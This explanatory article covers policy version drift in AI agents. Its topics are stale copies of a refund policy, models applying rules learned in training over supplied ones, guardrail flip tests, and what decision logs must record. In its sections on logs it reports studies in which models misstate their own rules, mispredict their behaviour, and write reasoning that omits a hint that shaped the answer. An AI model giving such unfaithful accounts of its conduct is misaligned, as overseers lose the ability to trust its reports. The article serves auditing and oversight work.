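An agent working on a long task rereads its own history, including earlier messages and tool results. A new policy changes the agent's instructions but not that history. *Updating AI Agents safely in production* (Van Dongen and Guardiani, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a fraud-detection tool scores a transaction 8 out of 10, meaning highly suspicious. Before the agent reads the score, engineers install a new version of the tool that uses a scale of 0 to 100. The agent sees the old 8 beside the new description, takes it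 for a very low score, and lets the transaction through. An agent can misread a past approval in the same way if the policy behind it has changed.

They propose letting each task finish on the version it started with, while new tasks begin on the latest one. Their company, Restate, sells software that does this, so the post is partly an advertisement, but the problem exists regardless of the product. Keeping each task on one version also makes it clear which release each step ran on.

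It can also keep an old policy running for weeks while a task waits for a person. This is drift only if the new version covers requests that were already open. Version 7 of the refund policy doesn't, so an agent is right to finish a 27 February request under version 6.

### The policy copies compared

| Policy copy | How an update travels | Where it can stop | Trace of a stale copy |
|---|---|---|---|
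| Program code | Staff install a new build on every server | A missed server | Old build number or digest |
| Configuration | An operator edits a central setting, and programs reread it or restart | Programs that read settings only at startup | A start time earlier than the edit |
| Feature flag | Programs fetch values from a flag service | Lost connection; old fallback in the code | Old or fallback value, if the program logs it |
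| Policy bundle | Instances download, verify and activate a file | Failed verification; unreachable server | Old revision identifier; activation failure in the status report |
| System prompt | The application fetches it through a local cache | Expired cache entry; old fallback prompt | Old version or digest, if the application logs it |
| Instruction file | Version control copies it to each machine, and the agent loads it | Machine out of step; session already open | Old file version; a session start earlier than the edit |
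| Retrieved document | Staff approve it, and software replaces its passages in the index | Approval queue; old passages still in the index; poor ranking | Old passage or document version in the retrieval log |
| Agent memory | The agent writes a new entry, and software replaces or marks the old one | Failure to match the entries; search that ignores the marks | Old entry, with its date if the store keeps one |
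| Conversation or workflow history | New tasks start on the new version, while open tasks keep their history | Old results under new instructions; tasks tied to an old version | Steps dated before the change; the task's release number |

### When copies disagree

One rule often sits in several copies because different parts of a system need it in different forms. The payment code needs a number, the model needs an instruction, customers need a help page, and engineers need a fallback for outages. A different team may maintain each copy. If the rule changes and only one team updates its copy, the others will still contain the old rule.

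Suppose the retailer puts version 7 in the system prompt of all 20 instances on 1 March, but nobody updates the help page in the retrieval store. On 15 March a customer asks for a refund 45 days after purchase. The software retrieves the help page because it matches the question, so the model receives a 30-day limit in its prompt and a 60-day limit in the page. The model may correctly refuse the refund. If it approves the refund, the outcome depends on a third copy of the limit, in the payment code. It may also refuse but link to the page that promises 60 days, much as Air Canada's chatbot linked to a page that contradicted its answer.

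All 20 instances share the help page, so this mistake could cost more than leaving one instance entirely on version 6, and checking the 20 system prompts would not reveal it. About 200 of the retailer's 10,000 daily requests fall between 31 and 60 days after purchase. If the model followed the help page in one of every ten such cases, and the payment code allowed it, the retailer would make 20 wrong payments a day, compared with about ten from the single stale instance.

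How often a model would follow the page is hard to predict. *Stale-Document Poisoning* finds that outdated documents can make a model wrongly answer questions it gets right without them, and that telling the model to follow the documents makes this worse. In that paper, however, the documents compete with what the model learned in training, not with a system prompt. In Murshed's tests, reversing the order of the same five search results changed the effect of the newest-first method on Qwen2.5 from a loss of 22.9 percentage points to a gain of 13.9. The outcome in the refund case might also depend on which text comes first.

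The retailer could instruct the model to trust its prompt over any retrieved page. That would fix this case, but the newest rule won't always be in the prompt. If version 8 reached the help page first, the model would follow the outdated rule in its prompt.

Agents can create such conflicts themselves when they edit documentation. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures in copies of the repository, with and without the fix that had followed each one, and ran every condition three times on Claude Sonnet 5.5. One task was to add an instruction file to a collection whose size was given in several documents. Without the fix, the agent left one or two of those counts out of date in all three runs. The fix was an automatic check that rejected the change and listed the wrong lines. With it, the agent corrected every count in the two runs it completed.

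Another replay tested whether the agent would follow a superseded decision. In the original failure, an agent quoted a decision from a log even though a newer entry had reversed it. The fix was a written rule to check the newest entry first. The replay ran three times with the rule and three times without it. The agent read the newest entry first in all six runs, so the failure never occurred.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. If a mistake happens in one session out of three, three runs would still miss it about 30% of the time. The original failures also involved other models, and the replay may have lacked whatever triggered this failure. The log was in a known order, whereas the refund agent's prompt and help page may have no dates.

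Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also tested whether language models could find outdated statements by auditing the whole repository. Three Claude models each made three attempts on a snapshot that contained 47 statements later corrected as out of date. The best performer, Sonnet 5.5, found about half of them per attempt, and false alarms were rare.

The audits did well on statements that another current file contradicted, finding 30 of 37 across all nine attempts. They found only two of the five that were detectable solely from the version history, even though the models had tools for reading it. Five statements are too few for a reliable rate. The full set of 47 was also probably easier than average, because an earlier audit by a language model had already found 22 of them.

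An auditor who compares files side by side can find contradictions between them but may miss a rule that is outdated in every copy. If a retailer's prompt, help page and payment code all contain version 6, the auditor will find no contradiction among them, even if version 6 is out of date. To discover that, the auditor needs a record of which version should be in force.

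## Why a model may apply the rules it was trained on

A language model may follow an older policy that it learned in training, even when every text copy contains the current one. Training adjusts a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. If the retailer trained its refund model on decisions made under version 6, the weights also encode that version's 60-day refund window. Nobody can change 60 days to 30 in the weights as they would in a document, so the retailer has to retrain the model to replace the old rule there.

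### How a rule enters the weights

Developers usually teach a model a rule by showing it labelled examples. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used texts labelled "safe" or "unsafe" to train a small guardrail, a model that screens another AI system's inputs or outputs. In use, the guardrail labels each text without being given a policy, so the rules behind the labels exist only as a pattern it has learned.

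For a refund model, the training examples would be past requests marked "pay" or "refuse". Under version 7, only the labels on requests made 31 to 60 days after purchase are wrong. The retailer would have to find and correct them, retrain the model and install the new weights on all 20 instances. If it only added new examples, the model would still learn the 60-day window from the old ones. The Oversight Board had this risk in mind when it asked Facebook to check its classifiers' training data for wrongful removals.

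Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) note in *LPG* that guardrails built around a fixed list of risk categories need retraining for a new policy, and that rules change faster than developers can retrain them.

Developers can also train a model on a written policy. In *SingGuard*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) did this for a guardrail that screens text and images. They gave a "teacher" model the full rules, including sub-clauses, examples and exceptions, and had it judge each case rule by rule. They then trained their own model on more than a million of these written judgements, often paired with prompts that contained only summaries or titles of the rules.

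Training a model on prompts that give only a rule's title teaches it to fill in the details from its weights. That helps as long as the rule stays the same. But if an operator later adds an exception and still supplies only the title, nothing in the prompt shows that the rule has changed.

### Models that read the policy at the time of use

Other models take the policy as part of their input. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of guardrail models that anyone can download. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that they interpret a policy supplied by the developer each time they classify a message. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls this "bring-your-own-policy". The developer can change a rule by editing the policy text, without changing the models' weights.

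Organisations still have reasons to train rules into a model's weights. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports from OpenAI's technical report that large classifiers trained on labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard on some complex risks, and that gpt-oss-safeguard can take too much computing time to run on everything. Zhao and colleagues offer both designs, a small model for speed and a larger one that accepts the user's own rules.

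A model may not follow the policy it is given. Bai and colleagues warn that guardrails trained on fixed rules learn to associate certain content with certain labels, and may keep applying those labels when the prompt contains a new rule.

This can make an accurate log misleading, because the log records which text the model received but not whether that text determined the answer. Suppose the retailer trained its refund model on last year's decisions and puts version 7 in the system prompt on 1 March. On 15 March, a customer asks for a refund 45 days after purchase, and the model approves it. The decision record correctly contains the digest of version 7, since the software sent that version to the model. But if the approval came from the 60-day rule in the weights, the runtime policy was still version 6.

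### The flip test

A flip test checks whether the supplied policy affects the answer. The tester keeps the input fixed and changes the policy so that the correct answer reverses. For example, the tester submits the 45-day request once with version 6 and once with version 7. The model passes only if it approves the request under version 6 and refuses it under version 7.

Both answers have to be right because a model that ignores the policy will get one of them right anyway. If it approves everything, it scores 50% on single answers and 0% on pairs. A model that guesses each answer at random would get 25% of pairs right.

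*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind for image guardrails, with 2,000 cases made from 265 images and 28 policies. A medical policy might allow nudity in an educational picture, for instance, while a family policy blocks it. Three models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it showed a real weapon, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A program then applied each policy's rules to those facts to produce the correct answers.

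Song and colleagues call their measure the Policy Shift Score. They group cases that share an image and a risk category, and pair up those within a group whose correct answers differ. If $G$ is the set of groups with at least one such pair, the score is

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} \frac{\text{pairs in } g \text{ with both answers right}}{\text{all pairs in } g}.$$

| Model | Single answers right | Policy Shift Score |
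|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B (guardrail) | 52.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 (guardrail) | 51.4% | 1.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B (trained for this task) | 78.1% | 72.1% |

People got 89% of single answers right, so the questions were mostly answerable. Llama Guard 4 got about half its single answers right but only 1.6% of complete pairs, far below what random guessing would achieve. It must have given nearly every image the same answer under both policies.

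That could still happen because the model follows rules from training, misreads the supplied policy, or gives the same answer whatever the content. Some of Song and colleagues' results clearly suggest the last of these. On the policies they set aside to test generalisation, the small model Qwen3.5-2B caught no violations, which is what would happen if a model always answered "safe". On the other policies, Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored almost exactly what a model that always answers "unsafe" would score. Llama Guard 4 varied its answers from image to image but hardly ever from policy to policy, which is closer to what fixed rules in the weights would produce.

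### Removing the violated rule

Li and colleagues ran a one-way version of the test. They took conversations that each broke at least one rule in a list, removed only the broken rules, and checked whether the model's verdict changed to "safe". The verdict changed in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, and in 82% for a variant that writes out its reasoning first. It changed in only 36% for DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail trained to apply rules supplied by the user.

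Li and colleagues conclude that the specialised training eroded DynaGuard-8B's ability to reason about policies. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because they omit how often each model was right before the rule was removed. We can estimate this from the paper's accuracy and F1 scores. (F1 combines the share of violations that a model catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.) The estimates in the table assume that the scores describe the same test set, as matching F1 values suggest, and that the flip rate covers only the violations that a model had caught.

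| Model | Violations caught per 1,000 conversations | Changed to "safe" after removal | Both answers right per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68 | 64% | 43 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 215 | 82% | 176 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 184 | 36% | 66 |

If those assumptions hold, DynaGuard-8B got more pairs right than plain Qwen3-4B. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict more readily but had caught far fewer violations to begin with. The variant with reasoning did better on both measures.

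When Li and colleagues removed the whole list, all three models defaulted to "safe". Some of the successful flips from "unsafe" to "safe" may therefore be due more to this default than to careful reading.

The same control casts doubt on whether DynaGuard-8B was applying rules from its weights. If it was, it should have kept flagging violations with no list at all, but its F1 score fell from 56.6% to below 6%. It flagged content when it had a list, even if the relevant rule was missing. Perhaps it interpreted the remaining rules broadly enough to cover the conversation, or having any list of rules made it more likely to flag content.

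Li and colleagues also shuffled the rules, which should not affect accuracy. On a separate test set, DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the reasoning variant's stayed at about 77%. Poor reading of the list would explain a drop caused by the order of the rules, but an old rule in the weights would not.

### Separating the supplied policy from the default label

Bai and colleagues' test is better suited to telling these explanations apart. It has four sets of 500 examples. In two, the supplied policy and the model developers' default rules require the same answer, and in the other two they require opposite answers. The first four rows of this table give the share of correct answers, and the last two are calculated from them.

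| | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-32B-Thinking | SingGuard-slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe by default, still safe | 94.4% | 93.2% | 91.6% |
| Safe by default, now unsafe | 38.0% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Unsafe by default, still unsafe | 52.4% | 64.8% | 75.8% |
| Unsafe by default, now safe | 73.8% | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| Effect of the supplied policy on the share flagged | 29.3 points | 41.7 points | 48.3 points |
| Effect of the default label on the share flagged | 17.5 points | 16.3 points | 19.1 points |

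Most of Qwen3-VL-8B's drop from 94.4% to 38.0% comes from a general tendency to answer "safe". The model missed almost half the violations even among content that was unsafe by default. It was 14.4 points less likely to flag content that broke a supplied rule if the content was safe by default. Favouring old rules over new restrictions might explain that part of the drop.

The effect of the supplied policy is the difference between how often the model flags content when the policy forbids it and when the policy allows it. Qwen3-VL-8B flagged 38.0% of content that is safe by default when a new rule forbade it and 5.6% when no rule did, a difference of 32.4 points. For content that is unsafe by default, the difference was 26.2 points, which makes the average effect 29.3 points. The effect of the default label is calculated the same way, by comparing content that is unsafe by default with content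 that is safe by default while the supplied policy's verdict stays the same.

In all three models, the supplied policy mattered more than the default label. SingGuard-slow, the version of Bai and colleagues' model that reasons through each rule, responded to the policy much more than Qwen3-VL-8B did, but the default label affected it just as much as it affected Qwen3-VL-8B. Since that label comes from the rules SingGuard was trained on, its 19.1-point effect on SingGuard-slow is the closest these experiments come to measuring how much trained rules override supplied ones.

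The estimate is still rough because the sets contain different examples, and a new rule against harmless-looking content may be harder to apply. Bai and colleagues also score each set separately, so their results don't show whether a model handled the same item correctly under both policies.

### Unfamiliar policies

One way to rule out rules learned in training is to test the model on a policy it can't have seen. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides policies for 1,000 conversations at three levels of difficulty. At the lowest level, each rule applies on its own. The middle level adds exceptions and conditions, so one rule can change the effect of another. The highest level rewrites the policy in fictional terms that the prompt defines. A model passes only if it names exactly the rules that the conversation breaks.

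| Model | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Fictional terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

The scoring makes these results look worse than they might seem in practice. Policies at the highest level have 33 rules on average, so if errors on different rules were independent, a model that judged each rule correctly 94% of the time would get the whole set right in only 13% of cases.

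For gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, the main difficulty at the middle level was handling the whole policy at once. Its score rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when Zhang and colleagues organised the relevant context and asked about one rule at a time. An old rule in the weights would not explain that improvement. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* reported that both sizes of the model outperformed the larger gpt-5-thinking in an internal test with several policies. However, the newer general-purpose models in Zhang and colleagues' main comparison all did better than gpt-oss-safeguard on average.

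The fall at the highest level is harder to interpret. The models may have relied on familiar ideas of safety that only worked at the lower levels. But the prompts also grew from about 2,800 tokens (short pieces of text) to 4,300, and the policies contained more conditional rules. Whatever the cause, a model can fail badly at applying a supplied policy even when no earlier version exists for it to follow, so training may not explain every failed flip.

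### Training a model to follow the supplied policy

Varying the policy during training can make a model rely less on the rules it learned. Li and colleagues gave almost every example a newly sampled and shuffled list so that their model couldn't memorise a particular one. Bai and colleagues edited rules and changed the labels to match.

Song and colleagues trained directly on pairs. Let $s^+$ be the model's score for the answer "unsafe" when the policy forbids an image, and $s^-$ its score for the same answer when another policy allows it. Their training adds the penalty

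$$\max\big(0,\; m - (s^+ - s^-)\big),$$

which disappears only when the forbidding policy raises the score by at least a margin $m$. Always giving the same answer makes $s^+$ and $s^-$ equal and incurs the full penalty $m$. Without this term, the average F1 score of their 7B model (one with about 7 billion weights) fell from 76.9% to 59.2%.

Even so, the training worked better on familiar policies. The smaller 3B model got 86.6% of single answers right on the kinds of policy it had trained on, and 61.1% on policies held back from training. People scored 88% and 90% on the same two sets, so the held-back policies were no harder for them. The larger model's accuracy also fell, from 86.3% to 69.9%, although its Policy Shift Score dropped by only about three points.

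### Finding the cause of a failed flip

To find out why its model fails, the retailer could give it version 7 of the policy and submit otherwise identical requests made 10, 29, 31, 45, 59, 61 and 70 days after purchase. The point at which the answers change from "pay" to "refuse" may reveal the cause, whereas a single failed pair shows only that something is wrong. This test is more controlled than an analysis of production decisions because the tester chooses both the requests and the policy.

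| Check | Model follows version 6 from its weights | Model reads version 7 poorly | Model has a default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the days since purchase | Pays up to day 60, then refuses | Makes scattered errors, or errors that vary with wording | Gives the same answer on every day |
| Remove the policy from the prompt | Still pays up to day 60 | Loses whatever accuracy the policy gave it | Gives the same answer as before |
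| Reorder or reword the rules | Changes little | Changes some answers | Changes little |
| Test the model as it was before training on version 6 decisions | The day-60 boundary disappears | Similar errors remain | The default may remain |

More than one cause can operate at once. For example, a model might follow version 6 mainly when the prompt is long and the new limit is hard to find. The retailer should also repeat each request several times, since a model's answers can vary.

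None of the four experiments trains a model on one version of an organisation's policy, supplies the next version and counts how many answers match the old one. Together they show that models often fail to follow a supplied policy, but they don't show how many of those failures happen because the model is applying an earlier rule it learned in training.

The studies also cover different generations of model. Li and colleagues' removal test and Bai and colleagues' four-way comparison used small or medium-sized open models, mostly from the Qwen3 family. Song and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, among others. Zhang and colleagues tested the newest models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but their test has no flips. The 36% for DynaGuard-8B is therefore a poor guide to how a frontier model would behave, and none of these scores can replace a test of the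 retailer's own model after its own training.

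## What a log must record to show which policy was applied

An auditor who suspects that the refund agent still follows version 6 can't reliably find out by asking it, because the model answers by generating likely text. If its system prompt is headed "Refund policy, version 7", it will probably reply "version 7", even if it still approves refunds 45 days after purchase. If the prompt names no version, the model may still give one.

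Some models take even their own names from the prompt. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) gave GPT-4o a list of pronouns and asked it to write "GPT" or "Gemini" beside each. When the system prompt identified it as ChatGPT, it paired "GPT" with words like "I" and "mine", and "Gemini" with words like "they", 98% of the time. When the system prompt identified it as Gemini, the figure fell to 6%. When the system prompt didn't identify the model, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both claimed to be Claude 2.0 in reply to leading questions like "Which version of Claude are you?" These are older models, so current ones may do better.

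### How accurately models describe their own rules

*Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) tested whether four models follow the safety rules they state. Each model answered five questions about each of 45 categories of harmful request, including when it would refuse and whether it made exceptions. A judge model sorted the answers into types of rule. The models then responded to benchmark requests in fresh conversations, and Mittal calculated how often their responses matched their stated rules. The test produced 47,496 observations.

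| Model | Behaviour matched the stated rule | Categories with no testable rule |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80.0% | 13 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.5% | None |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.4% | None |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5% | None |

Usually the model had claimed to refuse every request of a certain kind, and then complied with one. These scores may overstate the problem. Most of the mismatches came from reworded requests, which the models refused much less often than the originals (23% against 67% for GPT-4.1). A model may have a rule but fail to recognise a disguised request that falls under it. The first stage of scoring also looked for 48 set phrases, so it could count a refusal phrased differently as compliance. The judge was DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the four models, although Mittal describes it as external to them.

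In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can predict their own behaviour. They ran 12 model configurations through nine evaluations, measuring, for instance, how often each one abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed. They then asked the models to predict their own rates in different situations. The average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave a similar correlation, 0.28. The models seem to have described a typical AI assistant, though they portrayed themselves as less prone to harmful behaviour.

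Records of past behaviour helped, but an outside model given the same record predicted the rest of the behaviour better than the model itself did (0.28 against 0.19). Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of each model's own behaviour. The training changed that behaviour, so the models' new self-descriptions partly matched how they had acted before the training. A refund model retrained for version 7 might likewise apply version 7 while describing version 6, which would make an up-to-date system look outdated.

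Neither experiment asked a model to name a document that was in its prompt. This is easier because the model can copy the name, but a correct copy doesn't show that the document determined the decision.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log can keep that text. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined 10,276 cases across 12 models in which a hint had influenced the model's answer. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of them (69.7%), and the rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A refund agent's reasoning could similarly cite the 30-day limit, or no limit, when the agent had applied a 60-day rule learned in training.

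Self-reports can be accurate under some conditions. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a lightly tuned model with 32 billion weights scored 0.83 for faithfulness without being trained to describe itself. Models with 4 and 8 billion weights had negative scores, though they performed well on the decisions. An auditor would therefore have to measure each model's faithfulness before relying on its answers, which requires the same record of behaviour that asking the model was supposed to replace.

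A status report is a different kind of evidence because the software around the model produces it without input from the model. That software reads the identifier of the rule file it has loaded and reports it. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' system attaches a digest of its whole set of policies to every response in this way. A status report can also be wrong, for instance if a program reads the identifier from a new file on disk while still running the old rules from memory, but this is an ordinary programming error that an engineer can find and fix.

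### Four claims a log can support

Logs can show that a policy version was published, that an instance loaded it, that the software supplied it for a particular decision, or that the outcome was consistent with it. Each claim is stronger than the one before and needs more evidence.

| Claim about version 7 | Evidence needed | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer published it | A dated entry with the text's digest in the policy register, the authoritative list of versions | Some instances may never have received it |
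| This instance loaded it | The instance's own record of which digest it activated, and when | A cached prompt or an old help page may still contain version 6 |
| The software supplied it to this decision | A decision record with the digest of the text that the model or rule program received | The model may not have followed it |
| The outcome was consistent with it | All of the above, plus the inputs, the outcome and the text of version 7 | Version 6 may have required the same outcome |

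These claims separate faults that look identical to a customer. Suppose three agents each refund a purchase made 45 days earlier, although the retailer published version 7 on time. One agent runs on the twentieth instance, which never loaded the new version. Another loaded version 7, but its software sent the model an old prompt from a local cache. The third supplied version 7 correctly, but the model followed the 60-day rule in its weights. Each fault needs a different repair, and the retailer can't identify the fault from a log that records only publication.

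Even consistency with the outcome doesn't prove that version 7 caused it, because the two versions differ only on the discriminating cases.

Checking consistency also means working out what version 7 requires. A short program can do this for a numerical limit. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues say their system will repeat a decision if the request, policy version, evidence processing, thresholds and evaluation time are all the same, so the log has to preserve all of these.

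### A decision record for the refund agent

Here is an invented decision record for a wrong payment by the twentieth instance. The digests are shortened to their first four characters.

| Field | Example | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | RF-3815 | Links the decision to the order, the tool calls and the payment |
| Time | Request received 15 March, 14:31 UTC; decision made 14:32 UTC | Determines which version was in force |
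| Instance | refund-20, running since 24 February | Shows whether errors come from one machine |
| Inputs | Purchased 29 January; request made 45 days later; item not faulty | Allow the auditor to apply either version |
| Outcome | Paid $80 | Provides the result to compare with each version |
| Policy version and digest | Version 6; 8c41 | Identify the rules supplied |
| Digest of the full prompt | e07a | Confirms whether a saved prompt is the one that the software sent |
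| Retrieved documents | Refund help page, revision 12, passages 3 and 4 | Reveal old or conflicting text |
| Model snapshot | Provider, dated model version and settings | Helps to separate a policy change from a model change |

With this record, the auditor can see that the system used version 6 for a decision made two weeks after version 7 took effect. Without the instance field, the payment might look like an occasional mistake by the model. The auditor also needs both times to determine which version should apply to a request that arrived just before midnight on 28 February and was decided on 1 March.

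The software should calculate the digests from the exact text it is about to send. If it looks up the current version number in the central prompt store instead, it may record version 7 while sending version 6 from its cache, and the log would not show that the policy was outdated.

The full prompt contains the customer's message, so its digest will differ on almost every request. That digest can confirm that a saved prompt is authentic, but it can't quickly show that 20 instances share the same rules. The record needs a separate digest of the fixed policy text for that. Both digests are useful only if the retailer keeps the texts or can rebuild them exactly, because nobody can recover a policy from its digest.

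The model snapshot is often the least reliable field, because the provider controls what the name refers to. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked models from five providers whether to invest in startups whose founders differed in gender, origin and university. One model was still available under the same identifier a year later and still favoured founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Facchini recommends that providers identify the exact version that produced each response.

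A model name can also be false. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) identified models from their one-word answers to requests such as "Name a bird". It applied this method to 96 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models, and matched 92 to the model the provider claimed to serve. Of the other four, one served Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick, one behaved like the claimed model with its reasoning turned off, and two remained unresolved.

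Providers may also add text that the caller never sees. Parikh found that a one-line question was billed as 1,247 input tokens with Grok 4.7 and 12 with GPT-4o. The calls went through an intermediary, OpenRouter, so either it or the model's developer could have added the text. A retailer's prompt digest covers only what the retailer sent. Recording the billed token count beside the digest takes almost no effort, and an unexplained jump would suggest that the hidden text had changed. The count can still miss additions, because five models gave the current date even though no billed text contained it.

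Even a correct snapshot won't make a model's answers fully repeatable. Parikh cites a test in which Qwen3 235B produced 80 different responses in 1,000 runs with the setting meant to minimise randomness. An auditor should therefore judge the $80 payment against the written rule. Running the model again might produce a refusal, but that would not explain the original decision.

### Why a version name needs a digest

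Suppose an editor opens version 7 on 9 March to correct a spelling mistake and accidentally restores an old paragraph with the 60-day limit. The title still reads "version 7", and so does every decision record. From the log, the agent appears to have received the right policy and disobeyed it, although it followed the altered text. A digest of the policy text in each record would have changed with the edit, showing that the text was different.

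*KYA* gives a similar example, in which a one-line edit to a system prompt changes an agent's effective policy without leaving a trace in ordinary monitoring tools. In its 28-day illustration, the digest stays the same for 17 days. On day 18 somebody makes an unreviewed edit, and the changed digest triggers an alert.

Rewording a policy can change a system's decisions without changing the policy's meaning. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes a case in which a DeepSeek model judged an agent that had republished copyrighted health material. The model returned "safe" three times out of three under the original policy, and again when the policy was rewritten in the passive voice. Under another rewording with the same content, it returned "unsafe". This single case was chosen to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. Still, it is a good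 reason to log a digest of the exact policy wording, even after edits that a compliance team would consider too small for a new version number.

The log needs the version name as well as the digest. If version 7 caused trouble and the retailer went back to the text of version 6, the digest would be the same as version 6's. *KYA* handles this by creating a new version that copies the old definition and carries a note about the rollback. The retailer would call it version 8, and that name would show that the retailer had deliberately restored the old text.

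### Open Policy Agent's decision log

Open Policy Agent, the rule program that downloads policy bundles, can produce a log entry for each decision. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes the format. This is how an entry for the wrong payment might look if the retailer used the program to check refunds:

```json
{
  "labels": {"app": "refund-agent", "id": "refund-20"},
  "decision_id": "b71e09",
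  "bundles": {"refunds": {"revision": "6"}},
  "path": "refunds/allow",
  "input": {"case": "RF-3815", "days": 45, "faulty": false},
  "result": true,
  "timestamp": "2026-03-15T14:32:07Z"
}
```

In an Open Policy Agent log entry, the labels identify the instance, and the path names the rule that another program queried. The input contains the facts, and the result contains the answer. The most important field for detecting policy version drift is the bundle's revision at the time of evaluation, which shows the version used for that decision even if a newer bundle arrived a second later. If the rules have identifiers, the log can also list the ones that Open Policy Agent successfully evaluated.

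The documented format has no field for the bundle's digest. The revision is only a label, so it has the same weakness as any other version name. The retailer could use a digest of the rule files as the revision, or keep a protected list that links each revision to a digest.

The entry also leaves out the system prompt, the retrieved documents and the model snapshot, because Open Policy Agent handles only the rule check. A complete decision record has to join this entry to the agent's own log. Either the case identifier in the input or an optional trace identifier that other programs can share can link the two.

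Some rules depend on information that can change between evaluations, such as a reply from another server. Open Policy Agent can save these replies in its log so that a decision can be replayed later. If the replies make a log entry too large to upload, Open Policy Agent discards them and sends the rest, so an auditor may have the decision but not everything needed to reproduce it.

Whole entries can be missing too. Open Policy Agent retries failed uploads, but it drops entries that exceed any rate limit the operator has set. Operators can also write rules to leave out routine decisions. One example in the documentation discards every approval of a certain kind and keeps the refusals. Under such a rule, the log would contain the twentieth instance's correct refusals but not its wrongful payments.

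### Reconstructing a decision from its case identifier

Guda and colleagues propose an algorithm that checks whether a log contains enough evidence to explain a decision. It relies on every event carrying a case identifier and on the software numbering the events within each case as it writes them. Many logs lack these details. In their own deployment, Guda and colleagues had to change and retest every tool before it could pass on the case identifier.

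For a refund, the log might contain seven events: the removal of personal data, the retrieval of the policy, a model call to plan the work, the start and end of an order lookup, a model call to reach a decision, and the decision itself. The algorithm runs before the system makes the decision final, and works through these steps:

1. Fetch all events with the case identifier. If there are none, return "failed".
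2. Check the sequence numbers and the form of each event. If a number is missing or an event is malformed, return "failed".
3. Link the events into a chain of evidence.
4. Look for a policy in the chain. If there isn't one, return "incomplete".
5. If the case used a language model, check that the software recorded the removal of personal data and that no model input still contained any. If either check fails, return "failed".
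6. Look for a decision and at least one tool call. If either is missing, return "incomplete".
7. Check that the chain can be followed from end to end. If it can't, return "incomplete".
8. Test the events against the system's control requirements, including whether each policy was approved and effective at the time of its event. If any test fails, return "incomplete".
9. If every check has passed, return "complete".

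Any result except "complete" sends the case to a person. Suppose the twentieth instance retrieves version 6 on 15 March, but the register lists that version as valid until 28 February. The evidence chain contains a policy and a decision and has no gaps, so the case reaches step 8, where the algorithm finds that version 6 had expired and stops the payment.

Guda and colleagues define "failed" as a broken chain or a violated requirement, and "incomplete" as missing evidence without a proven violation. An expired policy violates a requirement, so by these definitions step 8 should return "failed", but it returns "incomplete". The customer's case goes to a person either way, but a retailer that counted only "failed" results as evidence of policy version drift would miss the expired policy.

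The algorithm uses an index to fetch only one case's events, so the search for a case with seven events takes about the same work whether the log contains thousands of events or billions.

### Five assumptions behind the guarantee

Guda and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns "complete" exactly when a case meets all their control requirements. The proof is short because the algorithm tests those requirements almost directly. Their published code also checks the result on randomly generated synthetic cases. In a real system, the guarantee depends on five assumptions.

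| Assumption | How it could fail at the retailer | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Every tool and model call passes through the controlled path, or gate | An engineer's script calls the payment service directly | "Complete", although the log has no trace of the payment |
| Events contain every field that the algorithm tests | The software never records the policy's digest | A check with nothing to test may pass |
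| The reference data are correct | The register still lists version 6 as valid on 15 March | "Complete" for a decision under the old policy |
| Data-handling components are in the permitted location | The program that removes personal data runs outside it | "Complete", although customer data has already left |
| Nobody can alter the log unnoticed | Someone changes "6" to "7" after a complaint | "Complete", based on a false history |

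Guda and colleagues regard a path around the gate as the main practical danger. Sequence numbers don't protect against this, because a script that doesn't write to the log never receives a number. The retailer could find payments made this way by comparing its bank records with its decision records and investigating any payment without a matching case.

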